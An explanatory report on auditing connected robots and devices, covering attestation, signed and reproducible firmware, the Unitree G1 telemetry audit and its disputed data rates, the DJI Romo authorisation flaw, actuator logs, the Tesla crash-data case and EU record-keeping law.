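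Even identifying which product runs an image can be difficult. Volkswagen's images carried part numbers but no model names, so the researchers looked up the numbers on spare-parts websites, which warn that their listings may contain errors. A robot's owner can avoid this problem by copying the software from the robot itself. If the owner blocks updates and copies the storage before and after a test, matching copies are good evidence that the stored software stayed the same throughout. This doesn't establish what the robot will run a month later, or what the same model runs in someone else's home.

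### What signatures, rebuilds and attestation prove

Three techniques can connect an examined image to a running machine, and each proves something different.

A digital signature proves who approved an update. The maker computes a hash of the firmware image, a short code that changes if even one bit of the image changes, and signs it with a secret key. The robot checks the signature with a matching public key and rejects an image that fails. Secure boot applies the same check each time the machine starts. Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which Surve and colleagues give as an example of a humanoid's AI processor, supports secure boot, but the robot's maker has to enable it.

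Software with a valid signature can still be written to deceive testers. Volkswagen's own portal distributed firmware images containing code that detected emissions tests, and signing those images would only have confirmed that they came from Volkswagen. An outsider also can't use a signature to determine which of the maker's many approved versions a robot is running.

European Union rules for new cars address part of this problem. United Nations Regulation No. 156 requires car makers to protect updates from tampering and to link the approved software to an identification number, which an inspector can normally read through the car's diagnostic port. The number makes it easy to spot a car whose maker has openly installed a different version. It protects less well against deception, because the car's own software supplies the number.

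Reproducible builds let an auditor check that a firmware image was compiled from particular source code. Compiling the same code twice often produces slightly different files, for instance because the compiler inserts the date. If developers remove these differences, anyone who compiles the published source gets a byte-for-byte identical image. An auditor whose result matches the robot's image can then study the readable source instead. The Yocto Project, whose tools many companies use to assemble Linux systems for devices, supports reproducible builds. However, the technique only helps an outside auditor if the maker releases the source, and makers of commercial robots often keep theirs secret.

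Rebuilding the firmware from source also verifies little about a neural policy. The weights go into the build as a finished file, so a matching result proves that the image contains that file but not what data or instructions produced it. An auditor would have to repeat the training to check that. Even with the same data and code, large training runs seldom produce exactly the same weights, because many processors add numbers in an order that varies between runs, which changes the rounding errors.

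Remote attestation provides evidence of what a machine has loaded. As the robot starts, each stage of its software computes a hash of the next stage before handing over control. A security chip combines these hashes in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. If *R* is the register's current value, *c* is the next component and *H* is the hash function, the new value is

*R*′ = *H*(*R* ‖ *H*(*c*))

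where ‖ means that one value follows the other. Changing any component, or the order in which they load, changes the final result. The auditor sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns the register's value and that number, signed with a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the robot from replaying an old answer. If the reported value matches the one for the image that the auditor analysed in January, the robot has loaded the same software and the January analysis still applies to it.

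This proof covers only the components that the robot measures. If the startup process does not measure the policy file, the maker can replace the policy without changing the reported value. Motor controllers often have their own processors and firmware, which the main computer may not measure. An attacker who alters a program in memory after startup may also leave the register unchanged. The robot also needs a suitable chip and a way for outsiders to query it, so the maker must have planned for attestation when designing the robot, even if the maker plays no part in the audit.

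Cars already have a weaker version of this. Under Uptane, an open standard for automotive updates, a car's computers send signed reports of their installed software to the server that manages its updates. The reports go to the maker, not the owner, and the standard does not require a security chip to produce them.

These checks on the robot don't cover a planner that runs in the cloud, but the planner's operator could provide attestation for the server. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its phones. It publishes the servers' software images for researchers to inspect, and a phone sends its data only to a server that can prove it is running one of those images.

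## Public audits of the Unitree G1 and the DJI Romo

In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, published an audit of the G1 that used most of the methods described so far. He took the robot apart, copied its files, analysed its programs and recorded its network connections.

He also read the robot's messages before it encrypted them, which is impossible from a router. A program on the G1 passes each message to encryption software, and because he had full control of his own robot, he could record the text at that point. This left the connections undisturbed, whereas an intercepting proxy often breaks them. He did not publish how he gained that control.

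### What the captured messages contained

The ten-minute recording, made on 9 September 2025, captured several messages of about 4.5 kilobytes each. The example message in the report gives the battery's charge (44%), cell voltages and temperatures, the tilt and heading of the body, and the position, temperature and voltage of the motors. It also lists the running services and how much processor time and memory the robot was using. The robot was set to send one such message every 300 seconds. The G1 connected to two outside servers within five seconds of starting and reconnected automatically if a connection dropped.

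This is strong evidence that the G1 sent detailed status data out of the building, but much weaker evidence for the report's claim that remote operators could follow the robot almost instantly. With one snapshot every five minutes, a gesture lasting five seconds has a 1 in 60 chance of appearing in the data.

Status data can still be sensitive. A robot that runs eight hours a day would send 96 snapshots in that time, enough to show when its owner uses it. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an article from CIIRC, a robotics institute at the Czech Technical University, points out that motor and orientation data collected over a long period can reveal patterns of movement and use.

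### Did the robot send sound and pictures?

According to the report's abstract, the data sent to outside servers included "audio, visual, spatial, and actuator data". The messages the report describes contain actuator data and the body's orientation, but no sound, pictures or maps.

The evidence on sound comes from inside the robot, where a voice program keeps both microphones open and passes the sound to an internal data stream, with no light or tone to alert people nearby. Mayoral-Vilches notes that this program takes up 14.2% of the robot's memory, or 1.15 gigabytes. That much memory could hold about five hours of uncompressed speech from two microphones, so much of it probably holds something else, such as a speech-recognition model.

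The camera records 15 high-definition frames a second. The robot's software includes an Amazon library that could stream video over the internet, perhaps so that owners can see through the camera in the phone app. Some of the robot's more than 40 internal streams carry laser scans, three-dimensional maps and satellite positions. The report describes these streams as combined "for potential transmission".

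In *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter companion paper, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) lists the audio, video and spatial channels but concedes that "limited telemetry inspection didn't allow us to confirm this". He had therefore identified a capability but had not observed the robot using it.

The capture is not enough to clear the robot either. It covered ten minutes on one machine and recorded only data that passed through one encryption routine. Live video handled by the Amazon library normally goes through a different routine, so the capture might have missed any such video.

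The companion paper does describe how sound and pictures could leak without going to Unitree. The G1's internal streams are unencrypted, so someone on the same local network could intercept them. A buyer worried about eavesdropping by a colleague or neighbour would have reason to act on that finding alone.

### Two data rates that do not match

A byte count could have mostly settled the question about video, but the report gives two sets of figures for the same connections, and they differ by a factor of hundreds. The table compares them, with the second row and the last two rows calculated from the others.

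| | First server | Second server |
|---|---|---|
| Rate given in the report | 1.03 megabits per second | 0.39 megabits per second |
| Amount sent in ten minutes at that rate | 77 megabytes | 29 megabytes |
| Amount sent in ten minutes according to the report | 187,378 bytes | 27,301 bytes |
| Average rate implied by that amount | 2.5 kilobits per second | 0.36 kilobits per second |
| Ratio between the two rates | 412 | 1,071 |

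The difference matters because 1.03 megabits a second is enough for clear video, while 2.5 kilobits is far too little. Confusing bits with bytes would produce an error of a factor of 8, and confusing kilobits with megabits a factor of 1,000, so no single mistake of this kind explains both ratios.

More likely, the higher figures measure how fast the most recent packets got through, not the average rate over time. Mayoral-Vilches calls them "delivery rates", and Linux, which the G1 runs, keeps an estimate of recent speed with that name for each connection. At 1.03 megabits a second, a 4.6-kilobyte message takes 36 milliseconds to send. The connection could then carry almost no data for five minutes and still show the same delivery rate.

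The byte count is puzzling too. At one message every 300 seconds, a ten-minute capture should contain two or three messages, or less than 14 kilobytes, but the robot sent the first server more than 13 times as much. Other kinds of message may explain some of the difference. Or the counter may have started when the connection opened, before the capture began. At the configured interval, 187,378 bytes would be about 41 messages sent over almost three and a half hours, and the true average rate would be even lower.

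If the byte count is right, it rules out continuous video to these two servers during the capture. At the data rates used earlier, 187,378 bytes could hold a second and a half of clear video, 15 seconds of small, blurry video, or perhaps one photograph. They could also hold about four minutes of ordinary compressed speech. Ten minutes of speech would just fit at 2.4 kilobits a second, a rate at which some military radios transmit intelligible speech. A transcript of those ten minutes would take up about 9 kilobytes, less than 5% of the total.

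None of the messages that the report describes contained a transcript. But messages sent at the configured interval would account for only a small part of the bytes. The byte counts also don't include a third connection, which the conversation program keeps open to another server. That connection is a more likely route for what people say to the robot, and according to the companion paper, it can carry transcripts of conversations.

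The companion paper repeats the two higher rates but not the byte counts, so anyone who reads only that paper would conclude the robot was sending enough data for video. Mayoral-Vilches does not appear to have published a correction to either document.

### Unitree's answer

Unitree responded to this and other security research on 29 September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) quotes the company acknowledging that users had found vulnerabilities and "network-related issues", and saying it had completed most of the fixes. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), Unitree says its robots work offline by default and need the user's authorisation to connect to the internet. It says a connected robot sends only basic data, such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore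 or the user's own region. Unitree also promised to improve how its robots manage permissions. Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) adds that the company says it collects no private or sensitive data without authorisation.

Much of this is compatible with the audit. A robot can leave the factory offline and still contact its maker within seconds of every start once its owner has entered a Wi-Fi password. The two sides disagree about what the owner consents to by entering that password. Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy policy, consent request or way to opt out. Unitree appears to treat going online as authorisation for basic telemetry. An auditor could test part of this by recording a new G1 from unpacking onwards, first without a network and then through each step of the set-up, and noting all the information the robot and its app give the owner.

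Whether the data is "basic" is also debatable. Battery condition and motor temperatures fit "health status" fairly well, but the term fits less well for the position of each joint and a list of running programs.

The location of the servers is harder to judge. The report places them in China, but the robot settings reproduced in it contain one server name for China and another for everywhere else. Alias Robotics' own case study, *Penetration Testing the Unitree G1*, refers more loosely to "servers in China and elsewhere". Registration records show who holds an internet address but not always where the computer is.

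Response times can sometimes rule out a server location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server answered a robot in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it could be at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. That excludes mainland China. But staff in China might still be able to read data stored in Singapore, and no measurement at the robot would reveal that.

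The report also states as fact that the telemetry breaks European and Californian privacy law, but the companion paper's conclusion calls the European breaches "potential violations".

### One measurement and its retellings

Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in these findings. It develops CAI, an AI security program, and presents the G1 audit as a case study for it. Mayoral-Vilches installed CAI on the robot and had it search for weaknesses in Unitree's servers, then concluded that humanoids need defences of this kind.

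That interest is a reason to treat his interpretations, such as the description of the G1 as a "trojan horse", with more caution than his recordings. The recordings are specific, and Unitree partly agreed with them in its statement. Despite his interest, he graded the G1's security B+ and rated it above the industry average in every category he compared. One of those categories is the absence of secrets written into the software, which is odd because the same report describes an encryption key that is identical in every G1.

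Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. CIIRC notes that the public evidence rests mainly on the two 2025 papers and that nobody has replicated it at scale across firmware versions. Both papers report the same assessment by one person, so they are a single source on what the G1 transmits.

Some publications stated the finding more strongly when they repeated it. IEEE Spectrum kept the uncertainty, writing that the telemetry "could potentially include" audio and visual data. But Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* states that captured samples show the robot sending audio, video and location data. The messages described in the two papers do not show this. The text of Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes streaming that potentially includes audio and video, but a figure caption reports that researchers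 found the G1 transmitting them. A buyer who read all three might think that several organisations had confirmed the finding.

A simple replication would be enough. Researchers could record the traffic of a few G1s on known firmware versions for a week and publish the number of bytes sent to each server. They could play speech in the room on some days and keep it silent on others, as in the smart-speaker experiments, and compare how much the conversation program sent. CIIRC similarly advises organisations planning to use the robot near sensitive information to record the first start-up, list all active services and establish what normal traffic looks like before accepting the machine.

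### Flaws that hand over control

In September 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control of four Unitree models, including the G1. According to IEEE Spectrum, an infected robot could infect others nearby. The two had first contacted Unitree in May and went public after it stopped replying in July.

Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more flaws on 27 August 2026. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that each gives an attacker full control of the computer that handles walking in the G1 EDU, a separate model in the G1 range. One attack, which starts from Bluetooth range, relied partly on Unitree's cloud service, which failed to check that a person asking for a robot's security data owned that robot. Laflamme says Unitree corrected this in July 2026,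 which stops the attack as he demonstrated it. The Hacker News could not verify which firmware version, if any, fixes the flaws in the robot itself, so an owner can't tell from the version number whether the robot is safe.

Flaws like these also complicate an audit. Makris warned that an intruder could make a robot send out data and refuse new firmware without the owner noticing. If an auditor then found an unexplained upload, the maker might not be responsible for it. Closing every way into the G1 would make it safer for its owner but harder for anyone outside Unitree to check, because reading messages before encryption requires the same full control of the robot that an attacker wants.

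### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

The missing ownership check in Unitree's cloud resembles a fault that came to light in February 2026 in a much cheaper robot, the Romo vacuum cleaner made by the Chinese company DJI. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new Romo with a games controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. He then extracted a security token, a piece of data that proved he owned the device.

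The servers accepted the token and gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could view live pictures from strangers' homes, switch on microphones and assemble floor plans. He reported the problem to the technology site The Verge and did not exploit it.

A server that receives such a request has to establish who is asking (authentication) and what that person may see (authorisation). Azdoufal's token was genuine, so the servers were right to accept it, but they failed at authorisation because they did not limit him to his own vacuum.

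An analyst who read the Romo's firmware would see a program that holds a token and presents it to DJI's servers, as it should. The mistake was in a decision the servers made, so the analyst would not find it in the vacuum's code. It could also have appeared or disappeared overnight without a firmware change.

A careful audit of one Romo's traffic could have confirmed that the vacuum sent data only to DJI, over an encrypted connection, and still have missed the fault. When a stranger opened the camera, the owner's router would presumably have recorded an upload to DJI, much as it would when the owner used the app. An owner who knew that nobody at home was using the app might have noticed the upload. But the recording would have covered the traffic only as far as DJI's server, so it could not have shown who was watching. If the servers already held a floor plan, a stranger could have copied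 it without sending any traffic over the owner's network.

Two owners can learn more than one by testing, with each other's permission, whether one person's account can reach the other's vacuum. A single success proves the fault, but a failure shows only that the servers kept those two accounts apart on that day. The same test, with the same limit, is useful after a maker announces a repair, because the owner of one vacuum sees no change in its firmware.

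Even this test sends unapproved requests to the company's servers, which may be illegal in some countries. Mayoral-Vilches found login credentials for Unitree's servers stored on the G1 and prepared to use them, but stopped for ethical reasons, so it is unknown whether they would have opened only his own robot's data or other people's as well. Azdoufal learned the answer for DJI by accident.

### A ban by place of production

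On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices", which it defines as mobile robots such as humanoids and quadrupeds, to its Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk (FCC, 2026). Most electronic devices need FCC approval before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and new equipment on the list cannot get it. The rule does not depend on auditing individual robots. The FCC had recently taken similar action on drones and home routers.

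The restriction applies to new models. Owners can keep their robots, shops can still sell models the FCC has already authorised, and the decision doesn't affect federal government purchases.

The FCC acted on a determination by a group of government agencies convened by the White House, as the law requires. In the passages quoted in the FCC's fact sheet, the agencies argue that networked robots are open to attacks on their data and movements, that hostile actors could control the robots remotely or use them to watch Americans, and that depending on foreign supply is itself a risk. The fact sheet mentions no particular robot, traffic measurement or incident. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*, citing Tech Times, reports that the FCC put Unitree itself on the list, but the fact sheet lists a product category and names no company.

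A maker can apply for Conditional Approval, which the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) can grant only if it finds that a robot or class of robots does not pose the unacceptable risks described in the determination. The fact sheet directs applicants to submission guidance attached to the determination. The finding is a claim that these risks are absent, and an audit could support it only for the software version examined.

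That difficulty is also the best argument for a rule based on origin. An audit of today's software cannot rule out an update that a foreign government orders next year, and documents can usually show where a factory is. But a robot's place of production is weak evidence of what it does, and mistakes like the one in DJI's servers can happen in any country. A new foreign model that never connects to a network would need Conditional Approval, while older models that send telemetry abroad can stay on sale. The category as the FCC describes it would also cover an American company's robot built overseas, but apparently not a foreign company's robot built in the United States, even if the same servers controlled both.

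The published criticism comes largely from China. In *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) cites analysts who expect the restrictions to backfire by slowing American robotics research. The analysts have an obvious interest in saying so, but Unitree's sales partly support their argument. According to Tech Times figures repeated by Humanoid.guide, 74% of the humanoids Unitree sold in 2025 went to universities, research institutions and individual developers. Unitree warned investors that future models might not reach the American market, while its main existing products remain authorised.

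The rule may also lead to fewer outside audits. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that security researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to obtain. American researchers can still buy and examine the current G1, but its successors may be much harder to get.

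## Actuator logs and independent physical measurement

The G1 sent its maker a snapshot of its motors every five minutes, which is far too infrequent to show how a collision with a person happened. A log kept on the robot can record hundreds of readings a second. For each joint, a full actuator log records the position the policy commanded, the position and speed the sensors measured, and either the motor's torque (its turning force) or the electric current from which software can estimate it. Each entry also needs a timestamp and the state of the software, such as the task in progress or an emergency stop.

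Such a log would grow by about 2.5 gigabytes an hour if it recorded four four-byte values for each of the G1's 43 axes 1,000 times a second. Camera images would add far more. Designers therefore have to record less often or overwrite old entries.

### Reconstructing a collision

The readings in this table are invented. They describe one joint of an arm carrying a cup, with the hand half a metre from the joint.

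| Time (ms) | Commanded position (degrees) | Measured position (degrees) | Measured speed (degrees per second) | Torque (newton-metres) | Software state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 60 | 4 | Carrying |
| 20 | 31.2 | 31.0 | 60 | 4 | Carrying |
| 40 | 32.4 | 32.1 | 48 | 9 | Carrying |
| 60 | 33.6 | 32.7 | 18 | 26 | Carrying |
| 80 | 34.8 | 32.9 | 2 | 45 | Carrying |
| 100 | 32.9 | 32.9 | −4 | 3 | Protective stop |

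At first the arm followed 0.2 degrees behind its command, and the hand moved at about half a metre per second. Between 20 and 40 milliseconds the arm slowed, although the command kept advancing at the same rate. The gap grew to 1.9 degrees and the motor pushed harder to close it, so the arm had probably met an obstacle. The software switched to a protective stop between 80 and 100 milliseconds, which means it took 40 to 80 milliseconds to react.

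An investigator can also estimate the force on the obstacle:

*F* = (τ − τ₀ − *Iα*) / *r*

Here τ is the measured torque, τ₀ the torque needed for free movement, *I* the arm's resistance to changes in rotation, *α* its angular acceleration and *r* the distance from joint to hand. Between 60 and 80 milliseconds, τ averaged 35.5 newton-metres and *α* was about −14 radians per second squared. If *I* is 1 kilogram metre squared, the average force was (35.5 − 4 + 14) / 0.5, or 91 newtons. Using the torque alone would give 63 newtons, which is too low because it leaves out the push from the arm's momentum. The peak force may have been higher than either figure.

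The smooth commands make it unlikely that the arm swung out because of a motor fault. But the log does not show what the obstacle was, and the readings could have been the same whether a child ran into the arm or was standing still.

The log also doesn't show why the robot took that path. The camera may have missed the child, the policy may have misjudged the distance, or a remote operator may have been steering. Stored camera images and a record of who was in control would help an investigator tell which of these happened. With the same images and a copy of the weights, the investigator could rerun the policy and check whether it produced the same commands, but would still have to work out why.

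### The robot writes its own record

All these readings come from the robot's own sensors and software. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) says a factory robot must sense precisely, execute its control logic correctly and keep people safe, which includes informing its operator correctly. In an experiment on a robot's controller, the researchers showed that an attacker who exploited software flaws could violate these requirements, and that the operator's display could misstate the robot's condition. The manufacturer, ABB, welcomed their suggestions and started work on a response, according to *Rogue Robots*, a white paper on the same research.

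The experiment concerned intruders and is not evidence that any maker falsifies a display. But a maker already controls the software without having to break in, and a log file can be wrong in the same way as a display.

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. When the robot writes entry *m*ᵢ, it also computes

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *m*ᵢ)

where *H* is a hash function and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the code stored with the previous entry. Suppose someone later changes the torque at 80 milliseconds from 45 to 20. The code for that entry no longer matches, and correcting it would change every code that follows.

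Anyone who controls the whole file could recompute all of those codes, so the chain is useful only if somebody else holds a recent one. A robot could send its latest code to its owner or an insurer once a minute. At 32 bytes each, the codes would add up to 46 kilobytes a day. Any change to an entry older than the last code sent would produce a mismatch, though someone could still alter or delete newer entries.

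If the software originally wrote 20, the chain would preserve that false figure. It also gives no protection against an event that the robot never logged. Remote attestation could help show that the logging program is one the auditor has examined, but a faulty sensor would still give it wrong values.

### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they named the ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) took up the idea for robots with a separate program for ethical reasoning. It argued that recording that program's internal states would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. That claim is plausible for written rules but much less so for a neural policy.

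*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris et al., 2022) sets out a draft standard for robot data recorders. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour, and new entries overwrite the oldest. The draft has separate fields for each actuator's commanded and actual values, and another for a decision and the reason for it. However, all the fields for what the robot sensed, decided or did are optional, so a recorder could apparently comply without storing any movements. Each entry has a simple checksum, which catches accidental damage but not tampering, because anyone who edits an entry can compute a new checksum.

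The researchers have tested such recorders in staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse accident that volunteers acted out in Bristol in February 2024. One wore a powered exoskeleton whose recorder stored 12 values once a second, including each elbow's position, torque and temperature. Two other volunteers, who had not seen the accident, then interviewed the witnesses and read the log.

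The investigators found that two accidents had occurred. In the second, the wearer fell while lifting boxes. Every value in the log dropped to zero when he fell, and the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. A broken data link might also produce zeros in some recorders, but the wearer supported the log by saying that the device had stopped responding to him.

The first accident was a scuffle in which a colleague fell and accused the wearer of pushing him. The log showed no arm movement at the time. But the sensors that read the wearer's muscles had failed to record that day, so the investigators had little confidence in the finding. The log also held only one reading a second, so a shove lasting 0.3 seconds had only a 30% chance of coinciding with a reading, and the whole collision in the table above could fall between two readings.

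Aviation and road transport have much more experience with recorders. Large aircraft have carried them since 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 kinds of data. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours and a car's event data recorder as little as 30 seconds. Household robots have no rules comparable to the American ones for car recorders, which specify the data and its format and require makers to ensure that a tool for reading it is commercially available. For years the American rules required only five seconds of speed readings before a crash, but a rule issued in December 2024 raises this to 20 seconds for future cars.

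### The crash data that Tesla could not find

Modern cars also store much richer data outside the standard recorder. A fatal crash in Florida led to a long dispute over who had this data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

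*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that the car automatically uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla, which included what its cameras had detected. After Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do.

Angulo and the dead woman's family sued, and from May 2023 they asked Tesla for the data. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it had searched its servers and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. An outside expert known online as greentheonly examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's storage. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion and a record that Tesla had received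 the snapshot.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. They also pointed to a police visit to a Tesla service centre in June 2019, when a technician described the data as corrupted. The technician swore he had not switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla later withdrew that account because other evidence contradicted it. Tesla said its failure to find the snapshot was an honest mistake.

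In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that there was too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data. She called its failure to find the data negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) goes further than the ruling in describing a cover-up. But Thadani and Siddiqui report an Autopilot engineer's testimony that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the copy in its central database.

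The recovered data did not settle who was to blame. An annotated video made from the data shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, the car was 1.9 and 1.3 seconds from reaching them. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla (2025) replied in a court filing that the car had given him one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds, including one that it would not brake because his foot was on the accelerator.

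In August 2025, the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it. Tesla asked for a new trial, partly because it said the evidence about its handling of the data was irrelevant and had prejudiced the jury. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Bloom rejected the request in February. Tesla's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber supports Tesla, but its brief concerns product liability and the size of the punitive damages, not the missing data.

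The expert succeeded partly because the police had kept the computers for five years. Tesla had suggested switching on the Autopilot computer, but he objected because processes that start automatically could have overwritten the snapshot. An owner who restarts a robot after an accident could lose evidence in the same way. The expert says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

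A household robot's uploads, unlike the car's, usually pass through the owner's router, where the owner can record them. A recording of a large upload to the maker just after a collision would be strong evidence against a claim that the robot had sent nothing.

### Measuring the movement from outside

An auditor can measure the robot's movement with separate instruments instead of relying on its record, as researchers did when they measured exhaust gases from Volkswagen diesels on the road.

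The main reference for force is ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition includes material from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work beside people. In a contact test, the robot moves into a gauge made of a force sensor, with a spring and a soft pad that imitate the stiffness of a part of the body. The gauge records how the force changes over time, and a pressure-sensitive film can show how concentrated the force was.

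The earlier specification, published in 2016, treats clamping separately from a brief blow after which the person can recoil. For the chest it gives limits of 140 newtons for clamping and 280 for a blow. For the face, the clamping limit is 65 newtons and no blow is acceptable. It also provides a simple model for estimating the peak force of a blow:

*F* = *v*√(*kμ*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*_H + 1/*m*_R

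Here *v* is the speed of the robot relative to the person, *k* the stiffness of the body part, and *m*_H and *m*_R the effective masses of the body part and the robot. For the chest, the specification uses 25,000 newtons per metre and 40 kilograms. The arm in the invented collision has an effective mass of 4 kilograms at the hand, so *μ* is 3.6 kilograms. At 0.52 metres a second, it would hit a chest with a force of about 158 newtons.

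That is within the limit for a blow but above the limit for clamping, so the same movement could be acceptable in open space and unacceptable against a wall. The model leaves out the force the motor adds during contact, which is one reason to use a gauge. But a gauge reading applies to one movement at one point of contact, and a policy that reacts to its surroundings may move the robot differently the next time. ISO 10218 is written for industrial sites, while robots that assist people at home come under ISO 13482.

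Motion capture provides an independent record of the robot's position. Several cameras track reflective markers on the robot, often with an error of less than a millimetre. The auditor uses the logged joint angles to calculate where the hand should have been and compares this with the cameras' measurements. If the hand is half a metre from a joint, an error of one degree in that joint's logged angle would shift the calculated position by almost 9 millimetres, which is easy to detect.

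The clocks behind the actuator log and the independent measurement must agree before an auditor compares the two records. If the arm is moving at half a metre a second, a 20-millisecond difference between the clocks would look like a 10-millimetre position error. The auditor can align the records using an event that appears in both, such as a tap on the arm. If a discrepancy remains, the log may be false, but the robot may also be badly calibrated or a tracking marker may have slipped.

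Sound is a cheaper source of evidence. Surve and colleagues note that passive acoustic monitoring can reveal operational data about a machine. Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja, who had also fingerprinted a robot arm's encrypted traffic, recorded a robot with a smartphone for *Fingerprinting Robot Movements via Acoustic Side Channel* (2022). From the sound, they identified individual movements with about 75% accuracy and whole workflows with about 62%. Accuracy rose to about 90% when they sent the sound through an internet call, even though call software discards part of it.

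These accuracies are too low to reconstruct an accident. But a microphone recording can still show that the motors ran at three in the morning, even if an auditor can't identify the movement. If the log shows no activity at that time, one of the two records is wrong or incomplete. A microphone does not measure contact force, and it also records the household's conversations.

### What the law requires and who may read the logs

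European Union law will soon require some robots to keep records. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has one record-keeping duty for software changes and another for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, including some that use machine learning. The AI Act has a separate record-keeping duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. An amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

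| Law | What the system must record | Minimum time kept | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, software changes | Interventions and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | 5 years after the upload | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machines | Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | 1 year | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Events relevant to risks and to monitoring the system in use | 6 months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

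The December 2027 date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring or policing, and the August 2028 date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Whether either applies to a particular robot depends on what it is for and which product law governs it. The Machinery Regulation excludes many household appliances. A robot vacuum cleaner would normally count as a household appliance, but it is less clear whether a humanoid sold for housework would.

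None of these duties expressly requires a robot to store the commanded and measured position of every joint, so a maker might meet them with a log of little use for reconstructing a collision.

The Machinery Regulation's records are only for showing that a machine meets its safety requirements, and the maker must hand them over only when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The AI Act also lets authorities demand the logs of high-risk systems. Neither law gives buyers or independent researchers a general right to read these records or logs.

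Owners have a better claim under another EU law, the Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025. It entitles the user of a connected product to the data its use generates, if the company holding the data can obtain it without disproportionate effort. This covers raw readings such as joint positions, but not conclusions the maker has drawn from them. A company can sometimes withhold data to protect trade secrets. An owner of Spot in Europe could use the Act to ask Boston Dynamics for readings from the encrypted service logs, but it is uncertain how much the company would have to release.

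In the United States, a 2015 law makes the data in a car's event data recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need the owner's or lessee's consent or a court order to read it, with exceptions such as federal safety investigations. The law does not cover robots. In Europe, a researcher who doesn't own a robot can obtain its data if the owner asks the maker to share it.

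## How observation can be defeated

There are two possible explanations for an audit that finds nothing wrong. The robot may have kept to the maker's claim, or it may have broken the claim in a way the auditor could not see. Let *p* be the chance, before the audit, that the robot breaks the claim, and *s* the chance that the audit would notice if it did. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the chance that the robot breaks the claim despite a clean result is

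*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a robot is violating the rules. A clean result from an audit that would catch 90% of violations lowers that chance to 1.1%. If the audit would catch only 10% of violations, a clean result lowers it to 9.1%, which is hardly worth the effort. Anything that hides a robot's behaviour reduces the share of violations an audit would catch, even if it was designed only to protect the owner's privacy.

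### Padding and constant sending

Privacy researchers proposed two defences against eavesdroppers who study packet sizes and times. Padding adds meaningless bytes so that packets of different lengths look alike. Shaping changes when packets leave and fills the gaps with dummy packets, so that quiet and busy periods look alike. An auditor at the router studies the same sizes and times, so these defences work against the auditor too.

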